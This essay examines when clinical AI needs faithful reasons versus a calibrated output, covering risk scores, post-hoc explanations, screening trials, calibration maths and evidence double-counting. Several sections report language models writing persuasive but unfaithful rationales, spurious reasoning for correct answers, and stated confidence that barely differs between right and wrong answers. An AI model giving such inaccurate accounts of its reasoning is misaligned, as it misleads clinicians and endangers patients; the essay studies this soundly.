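# Which clinical decisions need an AI system's actual reasons, and which need only a reliable output

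## What an AI rationale is and what can be asked of it

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or preventive care. Many current CDS systems use machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from past cases instead of following rules written by people. Many of these systems also give reasons for their advice. A rationale is the set of reasons an AI system gives for a particular output, presented as sentences, a score for each input, or highlighted regions of an image.

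Such systems are now in common use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80% of respondents used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions and cites literature, received 271 million questions from more than 950,000 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Those figures come from a study in the medical journal JAMA, three of whose authors work for the company; the French-language site Iamedicale summarises it in *OpenEvidence* (2026). About a third of the questions concerned treatment and 14% concerned diagnosis.

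An AI system can give a convincing rationale that isn't the actual reason for its advice. How much that matters depends on what the clinician has to decide.

### Three kinds of system

A risk score turns a set of measurements into a probability. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes one called CoDE-ACS, for patients who arrive at an emergency department with a possible heart attack. It combines the level of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood, with twelve other facts, including age, sex, hours since symptoms began, kidney function and signs on the electrocardiogram (ECG). Its score, from 0 to 100, corresponds to the patient's probability of a heart attack. A score below 3 counts as low probability, and 61 or above counts as high. The pathway recommends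 a second troponin test for patients in between.

The clinician sees the number, along with figures on how often a score at that level proves right. The number is a sum over many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and nobody can follow such a sum by eye. Publishing the code does not make it possible to follow. In *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, Champetier, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026) released everything needed to run a similar score that uses only six to eight inputs, but they still warn that its internal logic is "not entirely transparent" to the emergency physician.

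*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) discusses a project that sorted MRI brain scans into four classes, from no dementia to moderate dementia. The developers used three different neural networks, each with an accuracy above 82% on test scans. To show which parts of the brain mattered to the classification, they added LIME, a separate method that builds a simple model to imitate the network on inputs close to a single case. A clinician using such a system sees a class and some highlighted regions. The highlighting is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or model produces after the output.

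Hildt points out that LIME's imitation of a network may not match how the network works, and in this project the highlighted regions partly differed between networks. The networks may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have misdescribed some of the networks, and the highlighted scan isn't enough to tell which. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* lists several classifiers in cardiology that take an ECG and output whether the patient is having a heart attack.

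A language model can write a diagnosis, a plan and the reasons for both in a single reply. To the clinician, the reply resembles a colleague's note, sometimes with references. The step-by-step text that the model writes before or with its answer is called its chain of thought. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) observe that these models write reasons by default, and that they can give spurious reasoning for a correct answer or a persuasive rationale for a wrong one.

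Medical training encourages doctors to read a written rationale as a record of thinking. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed the instruments that medical educators use to grade reasoning and found that they generally rest on the assumption that what a person writes is a meaningful account of how that person reasoned. Evaluators have to test that assumption for a language model, and Jiang and colleagues rate this as the most weakly covered part of clinical evaluation.

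Some software gives no reasons. Hildt describes a Danish system that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers had, and faster. In a randomised trial, though, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than dispatchers working alone. Nobody has studied why, but Hildt thinks the missing explanation may have played a part, along with poor training and the number of false alarms. Results like this give developers a motive to add reasons so that people will use the advice, which is a different aim from reporting how the model works.

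### What a rationale can be

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the central distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. A faithful rationale reports the factors that produced the output. A plausible rationale makes medical sense to a knowledgeable clinician. A rationale can have either property without the other. A component trained on human-written explanations will produce text that people like, but that text is not guaranteed to be faithful to the model it is supposed to explain.

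Jacovi and Goldberg add two points that matter in a clinic. First, nobody can tell whether a rationale is faithful by reading it, because a reader who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the rationale. Second, faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They therefore ask whether a rationale is faithful enough for a given use, and they expect that none will be perfectly faithful.

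Some writers call plausibility "persuasiveness", but the two are worth distinguishing in medicine. A persuasive rationale makes the reader more likely to accept the output, whether or not the output is right. A busy doctor may be unmoved by a sensible rationale because it is dry, or may accept a claim in a fluent one that they would reject after a minute's thought.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, contrasted "descriptive" explanations, which stay as close to the model as their format allows, with "persuasive" ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. For example, a decision tree forty levels deep may describe a model well, but a developer may cut it to ten levels so that people can understand it. Herman worried that when researchers grade explanations by users' reactions, they end up, past a certain point, rewarding agreement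 with what users already believed, including their mistakes. In the experiments in *HIVE* (2021) on image classifiers outside medicine, which give some idea of the size of the problem, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

A checkable rationale makes claims that the clinician can test against the patient, the record or a source in the time they have. The time available matters. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, asks in its January 2026 guidance whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and presumes that the clinician cannot do so in critical, time-sensitive tasks. A reference alone does not make a rationale checkable. According to *OpenEvidence*, the editorial that accompanied the JAMA study warned that a citation guarantees neither a correct reading of the source nor its relevance to the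 patient. The clinician's expertise also affects what they can check, and between 35% and 88% of the questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field.

Calibration is a property of an AI system's output, not of its reasons. A score is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the event. A score can be well calibrated in one place and not in another. For example, Champetier and colleagues' score overstated risk when they tried it at a hospital in Heidelberg.

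### One patient, four rationales

An invented case shows how one of these properties can be present without the others. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department at three in the morning with chest pain that began two hours earlier. Her ECG is normal. Her first troponin is 9 nanograms per litre, which is between the two guideline thresholds that Doudesis and colleagues use. A result below 5 helps to rule out a heart attack, and 16 is the diagnostic threshold for women. An AI system that draws on her whole record puts her risk of a heart attack at 12%. Under the CoDE-ACS bands, a patient with that risk would have a second troponin test.

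Suppose also that an engineer has analyzed the system and knows what produced the 12%, which is rare in practice. The patient's troponin and age contributed, but the largest influence was the hour when the nurse drew her blood. In the hospital's past records, patients who had blood tests in the middle of the night tended to be sicker.

A faithful rationale might read, "The risk is 12% mainly because the nurse drew the blood at 03:10." A cardiologist would find this odd, since the time of a blood draw doesn't harm heart muscle. But the people who maintain the system need to know it, because the pattern could disappear as soon as the hospital changed its testing routine.

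The system might instead give the rationale "She has high blood pressure, and her father had a heart attack at 50." Both statements are true and are recognised reasons for concern, so the rationale is plausible. But if the engineer deletes them from the record, the system still returns 12%, which means the rationale does not describe how the model produced that figure.

The system might also advise, "A normal ECG and a troponin below the diagnostic threshold exclude a heart attack, so the 12% reflects only her age and she can go home." This is wrong, because troponin takes time to rise and her result at two hours cannot exclude a heart attack. For this reason, guidelines recommend repeat testing for people who arrive within three hours of the first symptoms. The advice is still persuasive, because it rests on two real test results and would leave a tired doctor with one fewer patient.

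A checkable rationale for the same 12% might read: "Pain began at about 01:00, and troponin was 9 at 03:10; guidelines recommend a second test for patients who arrive this early." Within a few minutes, the doctor can ask the woman when the pain started, open the laboratory result and look up the guideline. If she says it started at supper, the doctor has caught an error in the record before acting on it. This rationale leaves out the effect of the hour on the score, so it is no more faithful than the one about her father, but the doctor can still use it.

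Jacovi and Goldberg use an extreme example to show how a rationale can help users without being faithful. They imagine software that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the software reached its answers. They contrast this with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached rationale is the model's real one. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case for the judge, because the reasons themselves have legal consequences.

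### What can go wrong

The most obvious danger of a convincing rationale is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. The FDA's guidance distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice, as when the doctor accepts the persuasive rationale above and sends the woman home. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when it doesn't warn about a drug that is dangerous for her and the doctor prescribes it. Participants in a 2017 experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, made both kinds of error, missing prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acting on false alerts. The FDA adds that urgency makes the bias worse because it leaves no time to weigh other information. A system that issues no warning gives no rationale, so the quality of its reasons mainly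 affects errors of commission.

Automation bias means trusting the output too much, but an unfaithful rationale can also do harm by leading a careful clinician to trust it too little. Suppose the rationale says that high blood pressure raised the woman's risk score, when her blood pressure did not affect the score at all. The doctor notices that the cuff was faulty, takes a second reading and finds that her pressure is normal. The doctor might then reasonably conclude that 12% is too high and skip the second troponin, correcting for an influence that did not exist. If the doctor had simply followed the pathway for a score of 12, the false rationale would have made no difference.

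For each clinical decision, the question is what goes wrong if the rationale is convincing but does not give the model's actual reasons. One view is that nothing important goes wrong, provided the output is calibrated and someone has tested the system on similar patients. Another is that some decisions, such as whether to overrule the system, need the model's actual reasons, because a clinician who works from false ones will adjust for the wrong things. A third view is that evidence the clinician can check protects the patient better than either a reliable output or the model's actual reasons, even if that evidence played no part in producing the output.

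## The case that a calibrated output is enough

People who think a tested, calibrated output is enough point out that doctors already prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors didn't wait for an explanation before using either drug, because patients who took it did better. Supporters of this view argue that if evidence of benefit is enough to justify using a drug, it should also be enough to justify using a risk score.

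*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this position "reliabilism" and says its central demand is consistency. Machine learning models should face the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, and doctors already tolerate some opacity in those.

### Treatments nobody could explain

Reliabilists can also point to cases where treatments based on a convincing theory hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Oncologists gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, based on a similarly sensible theory of how chemotherapy works. This treatment did not bring the expected benefit either. Doctors who required a plausible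 rationale before acting would have had one for both treatments.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer that nobody has to choose between trials and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, and the patients in them often differ from the patients in the clinic. A developer who sees that a model relies on something clinically absurd can discard the model before anyone pays for a trial. This gives developers a good reason to want explanations, but it doesn't show that doctors need them at the bedside.

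The comparison with aspirin is more open to objection. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. A developer can answer that objection by freezing the model, although the patient population will still change. Their other objection is harder to answer. How aspirin works is a fact of nature, but people decide how an algorithm works, and their decisions can include value judgements. If software recommends chemotherapy and nobody can inspect the basis for the recommendation, the patient can't tell whether it prioritises a longer life over less pain.

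Cinà and colleagues reject the drug analogy for a different reason. They argue that medicine requires different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways that the operator has to control. But knowing how the machine can fail is very different from knowing why a classifier gave one patient a score of 61.

So the analogy with drugs holds only for a fixed model that answers a factual question. Anyone who uses it also has to accept the standard of proof that drugs must meet, which requires trials in patients and not just a high score on stored records.

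### Trust without looking inside

Durán and Jongsma (2021) give a fuller account of why reliability justifies trust in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. They apply computational reliabilism, a theory which holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produced them is right most of the time. In their example, software calculates chemotherapy doses. Because the software is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a particular dose is correct without following the calculation.

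They take over four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulation:

- Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They vary the model's assumptions to see whether a result is an artefact of one of them.
- They look at how similar systems have succeeded or failed in the past.
- Experts judge the system and its results.

None of these requires anyone to look inside a running program.

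Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace this evidence. Suppose that a doctor doesn't trust a skin cancer classifier, so a developer adds a second program that shows which features of the mole led to the diagnosis. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the classifier correctly. If the second program is also too complex to follow, the doctor has two programs to trust instead of one, and can only check the second by testing it. But if testing is good enough for the second program, it's unclear why it wasn't good enough for the classifier.

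This argument works well against a post-hoc explanation. It is much weaker against a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short points score, because no second program is involved. Véliz and colleagues also notice that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent, saying that trust doesn't require transparency but elsewhere calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Durán and Jongsma's main argument needs the first claim, and they don't reconcile it with the second.

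Durán and Jongsma think that doctors with a reliable output must still judge what to do. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of severe infection in a premature baby. One doctor starts antibiotics at once, for safety. Another waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both can accept the risk estimate and still disagree about how to weigh the harm of delaying treatment against the harm of treating unnecessarily. A list of the factors behind the estimate wouldn't settle that disagreement.

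### The "false hope" of explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a more practical case in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They reviewed the available explanation techniques and concluded that, for decisions about individual patients, these were unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make AI decisions transparent or reduce bias. They recommend thorough validation instead, both internal (on patients from the source that supplied the training data) and external (on patients from elsewhere), and they warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

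Heat maps, the highlighted regions that accompany some image classifications, can be unreliable explanations. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. A clinician who used such a map to check the diagnosis would be relying on something less accurate than a radiologist's reading.

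Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism mostly applies to images. When software highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether it responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place, because a pixel has no meaning by itself. Entries in a health record do have meaning, so if an explanation picks out a patient's glucose and body mass index, the clinician can consider whether those values make sense of the prediction. But the clinician still can't tell whether the model used them. The high blood pressure of the woman with chest pain was a meaningful entry, yet the score didn't use it.

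If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can follow it, it will miss some patients whom the more accurate model would have found. Cinà and colleagues accept that this trade-off sometimes exists but deny that it always does, and they cite a readable stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms. A reliabilist can accept that model because it is just as accurate. When the readable model is less accurate, the reliabilist wants evidence of what patients gain in return.

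### What calibration means

For a doctor who acts on a probability, "reliable" means calibrated: the stated risks match what happens to patients. In symbols:

P(disease | stated risk = p) = p, for every p the model gives.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 10% of a hospital's patients have a disease, a model that estimates a 10% risk for every patient is perfectly calibrated but useless. A useful model must also estimate higher risks for patients who have the disease than for those who don't, an ability statisticians call discrimination.

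To measure calibration, statisticians convert each stated risk into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a line to what happened to the patients:

log-odds of disease = a + b × log-odds of stated risk

The number a is the calibration intercept and b is the calibration slope. A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. Statisticians usually estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1, so that it shows whether the stated risks are too high or too low overall. A negative intercept means they are too high.

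A slope below 1 means the stated risks are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, patients the model gives a 90% risk have the disease 75% of the time, and patients it gives a 10% risk have it 25% of the time. This often happens when a model has fitted noise in its training data. An average can hide the problem because the overestimates and underestimates offset each other.

### When a wrong probability changes the decision

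Whether a calibration error matters depends on what the doctor would do at each level of risk. Suppose that the choice is between treating and not treating. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit B, and treating a patient who doesn't have it does a harm H. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

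The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If a needless treatment does 1 unit of harm and a needed one brings 9 units of benefit, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The doctor should then treat anyone whose risk is above 10%.

Now suppose the model gives a patient a risk of 15%, but only 7% of patients with that score have the disease. The doctor treats, expecting an average gain of 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 units. The real average is 0.07 × 9 − 0.93 × 1 = −0.3. The doctor followed the rule correctly but did net harm because the model overstated the risk.

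If the true figure had been 12%, the score of 15% would still have been wrong, but it would have led to the right decision. A calibration error does damage when it puts a patient on the wrong side of the threshold. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate the model is near the risks at which its doctors' decisions change, not just how accurate it is on average across all patients.

No model of disease risk can supply the formula's H and B, which depend on how bad the side effects are and how much a particular patient minds them. Durán and Jongsma's two doctors may have agreed on p and put different values on H.

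The probability of disease or death is also not the same as the benefit of treatment. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, but using it to send them home would be dangerous. Reliabilists answer that developers should validate a model for the exact decision it will inform, and that nobody should use it for any other. That answer is right, but specifying a model's intended use so precisely is demanding.

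### Breast screening: a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women

The strongest evidence for relying on tested output comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that practice or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

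*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These tend to be aggressive, so their rate is a good measure of what a screening programme overlooks.

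| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The investigators aimed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse than the standard. They succeeded, with a ratio of 0.88 between the two interval cancer rates and a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the same result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. That describes the counts fairly, but the interval includes 1, so chance could explain the difference. The evidence for the rise in sensitivity is stronger, though the rise appeared only for invasive cancers, not for those still confined to the ducts or lobules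 where they began. According to Lund University, AI-supported screening also found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Women in the trial had their mammograms as usual. Software then sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas before a radiologist read them. Neither the women nor the radiologist received the reasons for the risk scores, but the results were still at least as good as those of two radiologists.

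This supports the reliabilist, with two qualifications. First, the marks offer a modest rationale that radiologists can check, because they can look at the marked spot and disagree. Every woman in the AI group had both the sorting and the marks, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Second, the trial tested the whole screening arrangement, including the radiologists, and didn't require the score to be a calibrated probability. A score that only ranks mammograms well can be used to choose which ones get a second reader, and the trial measured the results of that use.

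### Eye screening without a doctor's interpretation

Screening for diabetic eye disease goes further, because no clinician interprets the image before the result comes out. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and treatment can prevent blindness if the damage is found early. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system, then called IDx-DR, that examines photographs of the retina in primary care offices. Staff with no training in eye disease take the photographs.

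In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary care sites, and analysed the results of 819. They compared the system with specialist graders who used better images. The system detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't.

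The patient and the primary care doctor receive one of two results: the system has found more than mild disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it hasn't and the patient should return in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, the system gives no result. It doesn't state a probability, but anyone can work one out. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system will refer 87 of them and miss 13. It will also refer about 84 of the 900 who are healthy. About half of the patients it refers therefore have the disease, compared with only 13 of the roughly 830 it clears.

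Half of the referrals are wrong, but a wrong referral only leads to a visit to a specialist, who examines the eye again and doesn't need to know why the software sent the patient. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so the next yearly screening offers another chance to catch it.

An immediate AI result can help patients who would miss a specialist appointment and so never receive an explained diagnosis. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI examination during their clinic visit or to a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group within six months.

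IDx-DR is less opaque than the patient's report suggests. Its designers built it around separate detectors for the kinds of damage ophthalmologists look for, such as small haemorrhages, which lets them examine parts of its reasoning that the clinic never sees.

### What a weaker reviewer adds

In both kinds of screening, other people or tests check the software's results. Elsewhere, the usual safeguard is a doctor who reviews the advice and can overrule it, but this protects less when the system performs better than the doctor.

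Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for one such system, MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. The system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Much of the improvement came from better underlying models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), so the same arrangement should improve as those models do.

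The physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals would usually give the hardest cases to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulated. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. Despite these limitations, the gap on typical emergency cases is large enough to make ordinary review look doubtful.

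Consider 100 cases like the emergency ones, of which the system gets 80 right. A doctor who substitutes their own diagnosis whenever they disagree will end up with about 47 right. A doctor who always accepts the system's diagnosis will get 80 right, and the review will have added nothing. To do better than 80, the doctor has to correct wrong diagnoses more often than they spoil right ones. If the doctor corrects a fraction c of the system's 20 errors and spoils a fraction s of its 80 correct diagnoses, the final number right is

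80 + 20c − 80s

and review helps only if s is less than a quarter of c. A doctor who corrects half of the errors gains 10 cases, and loses all of that by spoiling 10 of the 80 correct ones. If the system were right 95% of the time, s would have to be less than a nineteenth of c. The better the system becomes, the more selective a useful reviewer has to be.

A doctor can be that selective in some situations, most obviously when they have information about the patient that the system lacks. Review also has purposes that the formula leaves out. Durán and Jongsma want a human involved partly because someone has to discuss the options with the patient and weigh the patient's values, even if the diagnosis improves.

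The opposite mistake is ignoring a system that is right, as the dispatchers in the Danish cardiac arrest trial seem to have done. Some of their reluctance was reasonable. Hildt reports that, on recorded calls, the software's alarms had been less likely to be correct than the dispatchers' own suspicions.

If an AI system has an average accuracy of 83%, the doctor reviewing its diagnoses still doesn't know which 17 of 100 are wrong. To identify them, the doctor needs a separate, calibrated confidence for each diagnosis.

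### Subgroups that an average hides

A model can be perfectly calibrated overall and still give nearly every patient the wrong risk. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of a disease, and exactly 100 of them have it, so its calibration is perfect. But 40 of the 800 younger patients have the disease (5%), compared with 60 of the 200 older patients (30%). If the treatment threshold is 10%, the doctor should treat the older patients but not the younger ones, yet the model gives both groups the same borderline number.

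The remedy is to check calibration separately in each group, but the groups soon become too small to give a precise estimate. If 10 of 100 patients in a subgroup have the disease, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%, so the sample can't distinguish the 7% and 15% risks that led to different decisions earlier. Each patient also belongs to many groups at once, such as those defined by age, sex and other illnesses, and no validation study covers every combination. A reliabilist can point out that drug trials have the same problem because they also report averages, but that doesn't help a patient in a subgroup where the AI's output is miscalibrated.

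### Patients who change

A model also loses calibration when it moves to a hospital where the disease is more or less common. Suppose a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease adopts a model that was trained and calibrated where 20% did. Suppose too that sick patients look the same in both places, and so do healthy ones. The odds of disease before any test fall from 0.25 to 0.11, so every patient's true odds are about 0.44 times the odds the model gives. A stated risk of 15% now corresponds to a true risk of about 7%, and a doctor who follows the model does net harm even though the model hasn't changed.

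In this simple case the calibration slope is still 1 and the intercept is about −0.8, so the hospital can apply the same adjustment to every predicted risk once it has enough local data. A hospital should check a score developed elsewhere against its own data before relying on it. Champetier and colleagues' heart attack score, for example, overstated risk in Heidelberg.

Change over time is harder to notice. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges the severity of cancer and has learned that patients from one postal area, where a factory releases toxins, tend to have worse disease. It is right until the factory closes. The extra risk then disappears, but the algorithm goes on overrating the disease of people who live there, and some of them have surgery they don't need.

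Records may never reveal this error. Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can observe that it would have been harmless, and the patient's good recovery looks like a success for the algorithm. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials would expose the overtreatment, not the evidence of reliability that Durán and Jongsma propose. "Only" may be too strong, since a sudden change in who gets a severe diagnosis could alert someone. But a hospital that monitors a model just by checking whether treated patients did well will miss such errors. An engineer who knew that the postal area was driving the result could have warned the hospital on the day the factory closed, which is the commentary's best reason for wanting to see inside a model that works.

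### Language models' stated confidence

A conventional risk score outputs a probability directly, and developers can test it against thousands of outcomes. A language model can write "I am 90% confident", but it generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the number need not match how often the model is right. Developers can also estimate confidence with methods such as checking the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, or asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Clinicians mostly see the written number or a phrase such as "very likely".

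In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five medical specialties and had them state their confidence. The weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 63%. Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, answered 46% correctly with an average confidence of 76%.

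A developer who knows that a model is overconfident can correct those averages by adjusting its confidence scores downwards. The more serious problem is that the models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers, depending on the model. Rescaling the scores cannot make them useful to a doctor who wants to know which answers to check.

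Another study, *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025), included questions with the correct option removed. Most of the models still chose one of the wrong options, often with high confidence. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much stronger ones, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration, so each new model needs its own test on the kind of question clinicians will ask it.

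A wrong percentage can do harm even when readers are suspicious of it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast imaging cases that ChatGPT-4 Turbo had generated and two radiologists had checked. Each came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. Half the residents saw estimates that fitted the cases, and the other half saw estimates that were wrong by at least 33 percentage points. The researchers chose the wrong numbers deliberately, so the experiment measures how readers respond to bad estimates, not how often a language model produces them.

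The residents recommended the right management 84.0% of the time with correct estimates and 67.3% of the time with wrong ones. They did worse with the wrong estimates even though they noticed something was off, as their median confidence in the estimate fell from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale. Nearly all of the decline was among residents in their first three years of training, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The study was small and used written reports instead of images. But a junior doctor on a night shift is just the kind of person a hospital might give a risk estimate without reasons, and in this experiment doctors at that stage depended most on the estimate being correct.

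## The case that some decisions need the model's actual reasons

Doctors rarely act on a risk score by itself. They have to combine it with what they learned from examining the patient and from any test results that arrived after the software ran. People who want the model's actual reasons worry that doctors will count the same evidence twice, and that a model may be right for reasons that stop holding. They also worry that a recommendation may contain somebody else's values, and that patients can't dispute a refusal when nobody tells them the grounds for it. These four arguments don't all call for the same kind of reason.

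### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% risk of heart failure. The doctor then hears crackles in the patient's lungs, a finding that is, say, four times as common in people with heart failure as in people without it. Statisticians call that figure the finding's likelihood ratio. To update the risk, the doctor converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back:

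odds before = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111

odds after = 0.111 × 4 = 0.444

risk after = 0.444 / 1.444 = 31%

If the model had no information about the crackles, the doctor should raise the risk estimate to about 31%. If a nurse had already recorded them and the model had counted them, the estimate should stay at 10%. With a treatment threshold of 20%, the doctor should treat the patient only in the first case. The doctor can't tell which case it is from the model's calibration, because a model can be perfectly calibrated with or without the crackles among its inputs.

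Professional radiologists seem to make this kind of mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an algorithm's probabilities for each disease. The algorithm used only the X-ray and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The clinical history improved their readings, but the algorithm's probabilities didn't on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards them. With the probabilities, readings improved when the algorithm was confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

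Two errors best explained this pattern. The radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight, and they treated its probability as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting alone could never make the algorithm's help harmful, but treating the two as independent could. They conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the algorithm alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the algorithm's answer.

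A doctor may not need a full rationale to avoid double counting. An accurate list of the model's inputs would show whether the crackles were among them. The list would also need to show how much each input affected the result, because a model can receive a fact and not use it, as happened with the high blood pressure of the woman with chest pain. Even that isn't enough for an image, because the only input listed would be "the X-ray", which wouldn't show a radiologist which shadows affected the result.

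A list with weights can also mislead. Suppose the crackles aren't on it, but an X-ray report of fluid in the lungs is. Fluid and crackles tend to occur together, so the model has already counted much of what the crackles would add. The doctor needs the likelihood ratio among patients who have the same inputs:

odds after = odds before × P(crackles | disease, inputs) / P(crackles | no disease, inputs)

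If doctors hear crackles in 80% of such patients with heart failure and in 60% of those without it, the likelihood ratio is 1.33 and the risk rises only to about 13%. A doctor who saw that crackles were not on the list and multiplied the odds by four would get 31% and treat the patient unnecessarily, despite having a complete and faithful account of the model.

A reliabilist can point out that a hospital could measure the right ratio without inspecting the model, by taking past patients with scores near 10% and comparing how often crackles occurred in those with and without heart failure. That is probably the best solution for common findings that doctors always record. It won't work for rare findings or for information that never reaches the record, such as a daughter's remark that her father has been sleeping in a chair. In those cases the doctor has to estimate the overlap, which is easier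 to do sensibly if they know what the model used.

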